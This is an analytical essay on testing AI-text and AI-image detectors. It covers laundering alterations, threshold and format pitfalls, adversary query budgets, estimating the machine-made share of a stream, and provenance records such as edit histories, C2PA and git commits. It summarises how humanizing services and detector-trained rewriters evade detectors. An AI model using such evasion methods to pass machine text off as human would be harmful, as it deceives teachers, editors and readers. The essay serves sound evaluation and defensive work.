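Altering human texts as well as machine texts helps show whether a detector is responding to the alteration itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) applied the same changes to both and scored them with nine open detectors. One character-level change, invisible to a reader, appeared to improve a simple log-likelihood detector, raising its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.996 when only the machine texts were changed. When the human texts were changed too, the AUROC was 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the human texts at a threshold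 that had flagged 1% of them before the change. The detector was responding to the alteration and could barely distinguish human from machine texts when both had it.

Across two collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration showed a higher AUROC when only the machine text was altered. None kept a statistically significant gain once the human text was altered the same way.

Shill and Nandi conclude that tests overstate a detector's robustness when they alter only the machine text. This is right for changes that honest writers also make, such as correcting grammar or pasting text from a web page. But if honest writers hardly ever make a change, its presence is reasonable evidence of tampering, and untouched human text is the more realistic comparison. A good test reports false-positive rates for both altered and untouched human text, and estimates how common each change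 is in ordinary documents.

### Fixing the decision threshold first

Testers should set the decision threshold on untouched human content and then keep it fixed. Shill and Nandi set theirs so that 1% of one half of the human documents scored above it, then checked it on the other half. The false-positive rates on that second half were 1.1% and 0.9% in the two collections. Without such a check, a tester can't tell whether later false positives come from the alteration or from a badly placed threshold.

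Many published tests pick the best threshold for each collection of altered texts. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that this requires correct labels for the very texts a user wants to classify. It also hides any shift in the scores, because the threshold moves with them.

AUROC hides such shifts for the same reason. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased machine texts with an older open model, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while its recall at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing raised the scores of low-scoring machine texts, which improved the overall ranking. It also moved some high-scoring ones below the threshold, and a teacher using the detector would notice only this second effect.

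The human content in a test also has to resemble the content the detector will be used on. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors at 5% false positives on one collection and applied them to another, where false-positive rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2% without any laundering. Length can have a similar effect. At the threshold that flagged 1% of full-length human texts, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

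### Giving every version the same file format

In Zhou and Wang's image audit, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), compressing the images seems, absurdly, to make generated ones easier to detect. The researchers scored 800 real and 700 generated images by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild them, much as AEROBLADE does. The AUROC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after strong JPEG compression.

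All the real images had come from JPEG files and all the generated ones from PNG files, a format that doesn't discard detail. The added compression was therefore new only to the generated images. Compression probably makes pictures easier to rebuild, and this detector treats an easily rebuilt picture as generated, so a larger change in the generated images would make the two groups easier to tell apart.

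Zhou and Wang then saved every image as a high-quality JPEG before the test. The apparent benefit halved, from 0.022 to 0.011. The remaining gain came from BigGAN, an old generator that makes low-resolution images, for which the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.98. The seven generators contributed equal numbers of images, so the figures imply that the average for the other six fell slightly. A tester who looked only at the first pair of numbers would have called the detector robust to compression.

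The correction changed the scores on uncompressed images by 0.01 or less. A format difference can therefore leave the headline accuracy almost unchanged and still spoil the comparison between altered and unaltered files, which a laundering test depends on.

Formatting can give away the answer in text datasets, as image widths did in Chameleon. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined collections of scientific abstracts in which the human texts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files. In one widely used collection, checking for a double space was enough to classify 99% of the abstracts correctly.

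At least one public detector responds to formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the layout of human ones without changing any words. This reversed 42–58% of the detector's correct verdicts, after subtracting the effect of a similar edit that kept a machine-like layout. The 20–27% in the paper's abstract corresponds to the average fall in the detector's score. The average score from RADAR, another detector, hardly changed.

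The remedy is to convert all the sources to one format at the start, then apply the alterations, then save every version in the same way. Converting only at the end may undo the alteration being tested. In Mady and colleagues' experiments, cleaning up unusual characters just before detection raised recall to 97% on two kinds of character-level change, from 11% on one and 1% on the other, but did little for ten other kinds of change. Shill and Nandi found that simple cleaning reversed the character-level changes but not word substitution, which had cut Binoculars' recall from 74% to 30%. If a detector includes such a cleaning step, testers should test it as part of the detector and mention it in their report.

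### Dividing the results and holding material back

Results need separate rows for machine share, kind of edit and, for images, size of the generated region, with bins as in the inpainting tests. They also need separate rows for each generator, because an overall score can hide poor performance on one of them. A second detector in Zhou and Wang's audit had an overall AUROC of 0.69, but it scored 0.93 on BigGAN and 0.41, worse than chance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

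A text can be both diluted with human writing and laundered. Suppose a detector's scores for human and AI-generated texts follow bell curves of equal width, and it catches 93% of AI-generated texts at a 1% false positive rate. If half the text is human, the signal halves. Suppose laundering also removes 30% of whatever signal there is.

| Text | Caught before laundering | Caught after laundering |
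|---|---|---|
| Wholly machine-made | 93% | 63% |
| Half machine-made | 34% | 16% |

Testing laundered AI texts would produce the 63% figure and testing untouched mixed texts would produce the 34%, but neither test would produce the 16%. Epoch AI's imitations, the leaderboard texts and the WildFakeToolBench images all started as wholly AI-generated content. The exceptions are Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts and Wang and colleagues' federal texts, both of which began as human writing. At a 5% false positive rate, Jev flagged 57% of the federal texts after the second rewrite, while the other four detectors each flagged between 5% and 20%.

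The final test should include some generators and alterations that were kept out of the detector's training data, because the detector may have learned to recognise the particular ones it was trained on. Testers who train their own detector can easily arrange this. Nobody outside the company knows what a commercial detector was trained on, so the best substitute is material from generators and services released after the detector's version date.

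The choice of generator can affect a detector's accuracy more than the laundering does. In Shill and Nandi's data, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on text from ChatGPT and 0.43 on text from MPT, an older open model. The most damaging alteration lowered its overall AUROC by 0.18. Two laboratories could therefore test the same detector against the same alterations and get opposite results because they used different generators.

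### What the adversary knows and how often they can try

A test should go through several levels of knowledge and state a budget for each. The existing measurements cover some of them:

| What the adversary has | Measured case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the detector, one attempt | Style imitation (Epoch AI) | Detectors missed 10–18% |
| No access, but a purpose-built rewriting service | Humanized essays (Masrour and colleagues) | GPTZero missed 40%, Binoculars 72% |
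| Verdicts only, up to 75 versions per item | Image operations (Li and colleagues) | 69–100% of recognised images passed |
| A rewriting model trained against the detector | Adversarial essays (Masrour and colleagues) | The detector missed 7% |

The miss rate should rise from one level to the next, but it doesn't, because the rows come from different detectors and different material. The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Masrour and colleagues trained a rewriting model specifically to beat their detector, which still caught 93.2% of 2,000 essays, but they trained the model for only one round and let it produce one version of each essay. An adversary who could keep training, or try several versions, might do much better. Masrour and colleagues also had no commercial reason to make an attack on their own detector as strong as possible.

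A test is fairer when outsiders try to fool the detector. The US standards institute NIST runs a contest this way. Its *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* divides participants into three roles. Some teams build systems whose text should pass as human, others write prompts, and "discriminators" try to tell machine text from human text.

The query budget has to be large enough to be realistic. Jabarian and Imas paid an average of about 2 cents per passage for Pangram and 6 cents for GPTZero. At those prices, 75 queries cost less than $5, so a test that allows three attempts represents only an adversary who gives up quickly. Limits on repeated queries would make laundering harder, and a tester can measure the effect by running the same search with budgets of, say, 1, 10 and 100 queries.

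The adversary should develop a method on one set of items and use it on another. Otherwise the results will reflect changes that happened to work on a few images, as the best results in WildFakeToolBench partly do.

### Checking that the content survives

Getting an altered item past a detector helps an adversary only if the item is still usable. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived in the leaderboard texts. Of the 33 texts, 20 contained such details, and each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one detail in 35–65% of those 20. Most of the losses were reworded quotations, many of which were only sample phrases or terms. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11–58%.

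The more evasive services did not clearly alter more details. The rank correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero. Even the least evasive service altered details in 55% of the texts.

A test should record, for each text, both whether it evaded the detector and whether its facts stayed accurate. Suppose a service gets 80% of its texts past a detector and preserves the facts in 50%. From those figures alone, the share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. How much the facts matter depends on the adversary. A student may not mind a wrong date in an essay, but a company will probably mind publishing a wrong price.

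Automatic checks miss some of the errors that rewriting introduces. In one rewrite, advice to "rest 2–3 days before the event" became advice to take it easy the day before, but the checker counted the number 2 as preserved because it also appeared in another sentence. The checker's validation relied on other AI systems, so testers who use the checker should have people read a sample of the rewrites.

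For images, Li and colleagues discarded versions with a structural similarity below 0.75. This measure compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures. It catches heavy distortion but, as they note, doesn't guarantee that a picture looks natural or keeps its meaning. Altering a single digit on a number plate, for example, would hardly change the score. Catching such changes would require human viewers or a separate check of text and faces.

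### Reporting the worst case and its uncertainty

An adversary can choose the genre or generator that a detector handles worst, so the detector's worst result matters more than its average. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10% of all imitations but 48% (16 of 33) of the scientific ones that Gemini wrote. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that 48% is wide, from about 33% to 65%.

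Picking out the worst row also exaggerates its miss rate a little. Epoch AI's results have nine combinations of genre and model. If the true miss rate were 10% in all nine, the worst would still show about 18% on average by chance. Pangram's 48% is far above that, but a smaller peak could easily be noise. The safest procedure is to find the worst row in one half of the data and measure its miss rate in the other half.

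Dividing the results also makes each row less precise. Four machine shares, three kinds of edit and four alterations produce 48 combinations, which require 4,800 items at 100 items each. At that size, a miss rate of 10% in one row would have an interval from about 6% to 17%. Comparing each item with its own unaltered version helps, because it removes much of the variation between sources.

Zero errors need an interval as well. If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the probability that it makes no error on n independent human passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

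(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, so the 95% upper bound on each detector's false positive rate is 3/495, or about 0.6%. That isn't enough to establish a rate of 0.1% for either detector, which would take about 3,000 human-written passages without an error.

The 0.6% bound is optimistic because the 495 passages come from only 99 writers. If a detector flags one passage by a writer, it is more likely to flag that writer's others. At the extreme, if all five passages by each writer always get the same result, the test has only 99 independent cases and the bound rises to 3%. The true bound lies somewhere between, and 3,000 passages from 3,000 writers would be much stronger evidence than 3,000 from 600. The 99 were also established writers, so the bound may not hold for students or people writing in a second language.

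Every result also needs the detector's version and the date of the test, since companies can update their products without notice. Epoch AI lists the exact versions it used, which were current in June 2026. Jabarian and Imas propose routine public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that institutions can adjust their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. Such audits would need fresh material each time, because a company could train its detector on any public test collection.

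## Monitoring streams that mix human and model work

Universities, review sites and software companies handle a steady stream of essays, posts, images or code, mostly from people who aren't trying to fool a detector. They want to know different things about that stream, and a detector that is good enough for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. A teacher has to judge a single essay. A researcher may only want to know how much of the stream is machine-made, without needing to identify which items. A company that runs AI agents may need to know exactly which lines an agent wrote.

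### One detector and 10,000 documents

In a hypothetical stream, people wrote 60% of the documents alone, had a model edit 30%, and had a model generate the remaining 10%. The flag rates below are real results from Fast-DetectGPT on the ARB benchmark.

| Kind of document | Number | Flag rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 5,940 |
| AI-edited | 3,000 | 30.8% | 924 | 2,076 |
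| AI-generated | 1,000 | 91.2% | 912 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 1,896 | 8,104 |

Under a total ban on AI, 97% of the flags are correct, but the detector misses 2,164 of the 4,000 violations. Under a rule that allows editing and forbids only generation, it misses 88 violations, but 984 of the 1,896 flags (52%) are wrong. Passing the detector also doesn't show that a document was written without AI, since 27% of the unflagged documents involved a model.

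These percentages would change with the make-up of the stream, so a teacher who sees a flag needs some idea of how common AI use is in that class.

People who submit several items also run a higher risk of being flagged than the rate per item suggests. Each applicant in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* submitted five essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled 1.6% of the essays "AI" or "mixed", but 7.2% of the applicants had at least one essay with either label.

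### Disputed verdicts

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told McGraw that several detectors had flagged a writing sample as machine-generated. McGraw says no AI was involved. The client hired someone else and told NPR the decision was based on experience and fit.

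How much evidence a second detector's flag adds depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. If each flags 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, both will flag only one human text in 10,000. The second flag adds nothing if they always err on the same texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the errors of the commercial Pangram 4 were too closely tied to those of the same company's open version of Pangram for Pangram 4 to count as a separate reading.

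NPR also cites a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and machine text, and in the same number of 40 machine texts that a person had rewritten. With samples that small, the true detection rate for each group could be from about 80% to 97%. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

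EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*, from December 2026, reports more specific comments from Spero, who called mixed writing the company's main area for improvement and described machine drafts that people then change as the hardest cases. This doesn't contradict the 37 out of 40, because it is easier to detect that a model contributed to a paper than to determine how much it contributed.

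Pangram's definition of "fully AI-generated" makes mixed text even harder to label because it includes text that was "initially generated by AI". A person could revise such a draft until few of the model's words remained, but the correct label would still depend on where the draft came from, which the finished text may no longer show.

Spero was responding to a dispute with the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who objected when Pangram suggested that parts of a post might be machine-written. Raymond had a research conversation with the model Sol 6.2 before writing the post. Spero said that bullet points in the post may have led the detector to overestimate the AI share. Some of the model's phrasing may also have carried over from the conversation into the post, but checking this would require comparing it with a transcript.

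Some disputes over detector results are partly about what "AI-generated" means. After Pangram rated a post by the investor David Sacks as entirely AI-generated, Sacks called such detectors bogus. Ronacher (2026) notes in *Interpreting Pangram* that people who use a model as a writing assistant will often get a score of 100% AI for posts that don't feel machine-written to them. They may accept the detector's account of how the text was produced and object only to calling it "AI-generated".

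Readers may also mistake the percentages for the share of the text written by a human or a model. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer spliced human and machine writing together in dozens of trials and always got a score of either 100% human or 100% AI. One passage rated entirely AI was about three-quarters human. Las Vergnas found the opposite error with a published article that openly quoted long passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the whole PDF 93% human and, with high confidence, labelled as human some segments that contained ChatGPT passages.

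Both are informal trials, and deBoer's may fall outside what the newer score was built for. Pangram says version 3.0 measures the strength of AI editing in what it calls homogeneous mixed text, where the model has influenced the whole passage. Spliced text is a different problem, but a user who pastes in an essay usually doesn't know which kind it is, so a score of 100% isn't good evidence that a model wrote every sentence.

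Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, temporarily closed submissions in early 2023 after machine-written stories helped double the monthly total. Clarke doesn't screen submissions with detectors but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke told NPR. That seems right only up to a point, because a writer can lose work without being formally accused, as McGraw believes happened. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to look more human. If many writers do the same, false-positive rates measured on older prose will gradually stop applying to current prose.

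### Turning a flag rate into a share

A detector that misjudges many individual pieces can still be used to estimate how much of a stream is machine-made, if its rate of each kind of error is known. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

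Let p be the true share of AI documents, s the fraction of AI documents that the detector flags, and f the fraction of human documents that it flags. The share of the whole stream that it flags is then

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, r is 18.96% and f is 1%. If the researcher takes s from tests on AI-generated text, as is common, it is 91.2%, and

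p = (0.1896 − 0.01) / (0.912 − 0.01) = 19.9%

Only 10% of the documents are AI-generated and 40% involve a model, so 19.9% is the answer to neither question. The formula has room for two kinds of document and the stream contains three. An edited document raises the flag count by 0.298 on average (0.308 − 0.01), and a generated one by 0.902, so the formula counts each edited document as 0.33 of a generated one:

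10% + 0.33 × 30% = 19.9%

A stream with 19.9% generated documents and no edited ones would have the same 19.9% flag rate, and so would one with 60% edited documents and no generated ones. Collecting more data therefore wouldn't distinguish between these streams.

A researcher who wants the share of documents with any AI involvement could instead set s to the flag rate for edited and generated documents together, which is 1,836 out of 4,000, or 45.9%. The formula then returns the correct 40%. That value of s is correct only while there are three edited documents for every generated one. Suppose that a year later 10% of the documents are edited and 30% are generated. The detector now flags 31% of the stream, and the formula's estimate rises to 67% even though total involvement is still 40%.

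Errors in s and f matter even with only two classes. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people. They also stress that error rates measured in the validation group must hold in the population under study. This requirement is the weak point for AI detectors, because flag rates on edited text vary so much with the editing model and the prompt.

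*LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (2026) applies the correction to scientific preprints. It sensibly takes f from papers of 2020–2022, but it also assumes that the detector misses practically no machine text. That assumption makes the estimate too low whenever the detector does miss some, and on the invented stream it would give 18.1%.

There are also methods that skip individual verdicts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how often scientists and models use each word, from old peer reviews and from reviews that a model wrote following the same instructions. If P(x) and Q(x) are the resulting probabilities of a document x, the method looks for the share α that makes the whole collection most probable under

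(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

This avoids a decision threshold, but the formula still treats each review as either human-written or model-generated. A human-written review polished by a model is neither, so its effect on α depends on how closely its vocabulary resembles that of the generated reviews.

### Adding a class for edited text

A detector with three verdicts can separate what the two-class correction lumps together. The classifier that Shan and colleagues trained on 14 features of style is a convenient example, because they published how often it confuses each pair of classes. If h, e and g are the true shares of human, edited and generated documents, its verdicts should come out as

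called human = 0.745h + 0.319e + 0.050g

called edited = 0.191h + 0.626e + 0.058g

called generated = 0.064h + 0.055e + 0.892g

For the invented stream, this gives 54.8% "human", 30.8% "edited" and 14.4% "generated". A researcher who knows the coefficients can use those three numbers to solve the equations and get back 60%, 30% and 10%. With 10,000 documents, chance would move the estimate for edited text by about one percentage point.

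The classifier still judges individual documents poorly. It labels 3,082 documents "edited", close to the true 3,000, but only 1,878 of those are edited. The rest are mostly human documents, and their number roughly offsets that of the edited ones it misses. A university could use this classifier to track AI editing across a year group, but should never use it to discipline a student.

The estimate also depends on accurate coefficients. Suppose people in the stream edit more lightly than in the test data, so that the classifier recognises 50% of edited documents instead of 62.6% and labels the additional misses as human. The equations then put edited text at 21% instead of 30%, while the estimate for generated text barely moves, at 9.9%. Shares of edited text therefore need much wider error bars than shares of generated text, and the usual formulas for sampling error don't include this uncertainty.

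The best coefficients come from the stream itself. If a university could use drafts and edit histories to establish how 400 randomly chosen essays were written, it could measure the detector's error rates on the kind of text it is monitoring. It might not even need the detector, because the sample alone would give the share of edited essays to within about 4.5 percentage points. But students who broke the rules are more likely to refuse to share their histories, so dropping refusals from the sample will lead the university to underestimate AI use.

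### What prevalence studies do with mixed items

Visokay and colleagues made the most ambitious recent estimate. They sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the public web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with the open version of Pangram and the English ones with Binoculars as well. (Binoculars caught only 15% of non-English AI text on their benchmark.)

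Their statistical model extends the Rogan-Gladen idea. It uses snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often each detector flags human pages, separately for different languages, text lengths and kinds of website. It uses four labelled benchmarks to estimate how much AI text each detector misses. The model lets these error rates vary and includes their uncertainty in the final estimate. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

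The study treats generated and edited text as one class, so the 24% includes both a spam site generated without human review and a hairdresser's site where a chatbot tidied up the opening hours. The interval is narrow because it applies to that combined class and takes the model's assumptions as given. If the edits on real web pages are lighter than those in the benchmarks, the true share is higher. If the balance between generating and editing has shifted since 2023, some of the apparent acceleration could come from pages becoming easier to detect, as in the invented stream. The model allows for some drift in error rates, but researchers can't learn the actual mix of pages on the web from a benchmark.

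The newspaper audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports 5.2% of articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, then adds the two for its headline figure of 9.1%. It states that a "mixed" label doesn't show what the model did. This limitation matters most at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, where 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed.

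The admissions study leaves mixed essays out of its main count. Under this strict rule, GPTZero found that 56.1% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one AI-written essay. Including mixed essays and less confident verdicts raises the figure to 75.6%. The looser rule also flagged about 6% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT, but correcting for that only lowers 75.6% to about 74%, so most of the gap between the two figures comes from the broader definition. The result also depends on whether applicants or essays are counted, since GPTZero classed only 29.4% of individual essays as AI-written under the strict rule.

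*Synthetic Sources?* removes the mixed class by adding the detector's "mixed" score to its "AI" score and relabeling the text "AI" if the sum exceeds the "human" score. This turned 14 of Pangram's 17 mixed verdicts, and all five of GPTZero's, into "AI". The resulting table is cleaner, but it counts any text with a sizeable AI contribution as fully AI-written.

Sorting documents into several grades keeps more information than a yes-or-no label. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) graded 32,516 reports by financial analysts and classified 29 as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, 9 as mainly AI, 34 as mixed, and 33 as mainly human with some AI text. These make up 0.3% of the reports, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% would be enough to account for all of them.

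*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) divides each book into short windows and counts those that Pangram labels anything other than human. It classes a book as having no AI text if no windows are flagged, light AI text if up to 25% are, and substantial AI text if more than 25% are. A window lightly edited by AI counts as much as one generated by AI. Because a single flagged window moves a book out of the first group, longer human books are more likely to be misclassified. The detector's reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied to each window independently and a book had 300 windows, about 11% of wholly human books would land in the "light" group, though far fewer would cross the 25% line.

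### Evidence recorded while the work was made

A company cannot use the previous calculations to identify which sentences its model contributed to a particular document. A record made during writing is far better evidence of this than the finished text. Similarly, Masud and colleagues note that methods using a signature or watermark attached to an image are typically more accurate than those that look for anomalies in the pixels.

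The kinds of record differ in who holds them and in how easily they get separated from the work.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation log | The company that runs the model | That a model produced these words, for which account and when | Deletion, heavy rewriting, or use of another company's model |
| Edit history | The writer, an employer, or the maker of the editing software | The order in which text appeared, including pasted blocks | Copying the text into a new file |
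| Signed image metadata | Anyone who has the original file | Which tool made or changed the file, according to that tool | Screenshots, format conversion and many uploads |
| Detector score | Anyone who has the finished item | Resemblance to known machine work | Editing and processing |

A company that logs its model's output can search the log for a passage from a student's essay, even if the student copied or retyped it. Paraphrasing makes the search harder, though a few long matching phrases may be enough to identify the source. A match is strong evidence that the passage came from the model, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the student wrote it, since the student could have used another service or a model running on their own computer. Teachers generally can't search these logs, and a company that let them would expose its users' private conversations.

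Edit histories show a teacher how an essay grew over several evenings, and a 600-word block that appears in one second stands out. But the history doesn't show where the block came from. The writer may have pasted it from a chatbot or from their own notes, which is why Dycke and colleagues left such texts out of AITDNA. An edit history also can't identify machine text that someone retypes, since the log records a person typing every character. People copying from another screen tend to type steadily from beginning to end with few revisions, which might arouse suspicion, but some people compose that way too.

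Images can instead carry signed metadata. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds statements such as "created with a generative model", and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use a public key to check that neither the picture nor the statements have changed. The most common standard is C2PA. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) point out in *Unspectacular Feed* that the signature supports claims about where a file came from but doesn't show that its content is true. If a signing camera photographs a generated picture on a screen, the photograph will still get a valid signature. It is also unclear what the signature should declare when the camera itself generates detail.

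The metadata often doesn't reach the viewer. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the auditors uploaded files carrying standard AI markings. The platforms put an AI label on only 61% of the files and often stripped out the markings. Of the deepfakes that experts had identified on the platforms, 33% had a label. The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

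Unspectacular Feed is a prototype social network that records more than whether a picture used AI. People who post a picture can mark which regions a model changed, explain why, and attach the source image and prompts. Detectors have difficulty recovering this information from a partly edited photograph. Viewers can inspect the record, compare it with a detector's result, or blur the generated regions. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the creators said it helped them explain their decisions, but viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't always trust the picture more.

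The record depends on the creator's honesty and on what the creator thinks is worth mentioning. One interviewee had used generative fill to fit magazine pictures to a layout but hadn't disclosed it, because they considered it a minor adjustment and worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made. Another regarded prompts as private creative work. Disclosure was even rarer in the newspaper audit, where 96.5% of the authors in a sample of 200 articles flagged by Pangram said nothing about AI. The audit recommends that reporters log their AI use as they write. Even a careful log has gaps, because a reporter may not know that a source used AI. In one article that Pangram labelled human, the audit found a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used a chatbot to write a statement.

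### Code written by people and agents

Software teams already keep detailed records, because version control systems such as Git store each set of changes (a commit) with a name and a date. Code is therefore the easiest kind of mixed work to trace, if the team sets up the records properly. Guessing from the finished text is also least attractive for code, because programming languages leave little freedom in wording and good formatting tools remove much of what remains.

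By default, Git records the account that made the commit, which isn't necessarily whoever wrote the code. If a programmer copies a function from a chat window and commits it, the history attributes it to the programmer. An agent that works under the programmer's account leaves the same record. Teams can avoid this by giving each agent its own account, or by having it name itself as co-author in the commit message.

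Later edits can obscure even a good record of who wrote what. Suppose an agent commits 200 lines, a programmer rewrites 30 of them, and a colleague then runs a tool that changes the indentation of the whole file. Git's line-by-line view, which shows who last changed each line, will attribute all 200 to the colleague unless the user tells it to ignore spacing. The earlier commits still show what happened. But many teams combine a series of commits into one before adding it to the main project, which can make it impossible to distinguish the agent's lines from the programmer's. A team that needs to trace an agent's work should keep the original commits and the agent's own log of its actions somewhere the agent can't change them.

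Counting lines, like counting edited sentences, doesn't measure how much a change matters. A programmer who changes one condition in 200 lines of agent-written code may have fixed the only part that mattered, but the human share by line count would still be 0.5%.

### Marking rules in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, for example with watermarks or signed metadata. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this requirement, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market.

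LeeYouk and Karahalios note that the Act exempts certain standard edits from marking. The exemption covers systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. A spelling corrector clearly qualifies. A model that rewrites every sentence of an abstract but keeps its claims is harder to classify, because it changes much of the wording but little of the meaning, so the disagreement over polished text is also a legal one.

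Publishers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore publish a generated article without telling its readers if an editor had checked it and the paper took responsibility for it, but the company that supplied the model would still have to mark the text.

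If every company complied and every mark survived, a program that reads the marks would find the 1,000 generated documents in the invented stream, and its count of 10% would be correct for generated text. But it might find none of the 3,000 edited documents, depending on how companies interpret the exemption. A university that bans all AI help would need another way to find those.
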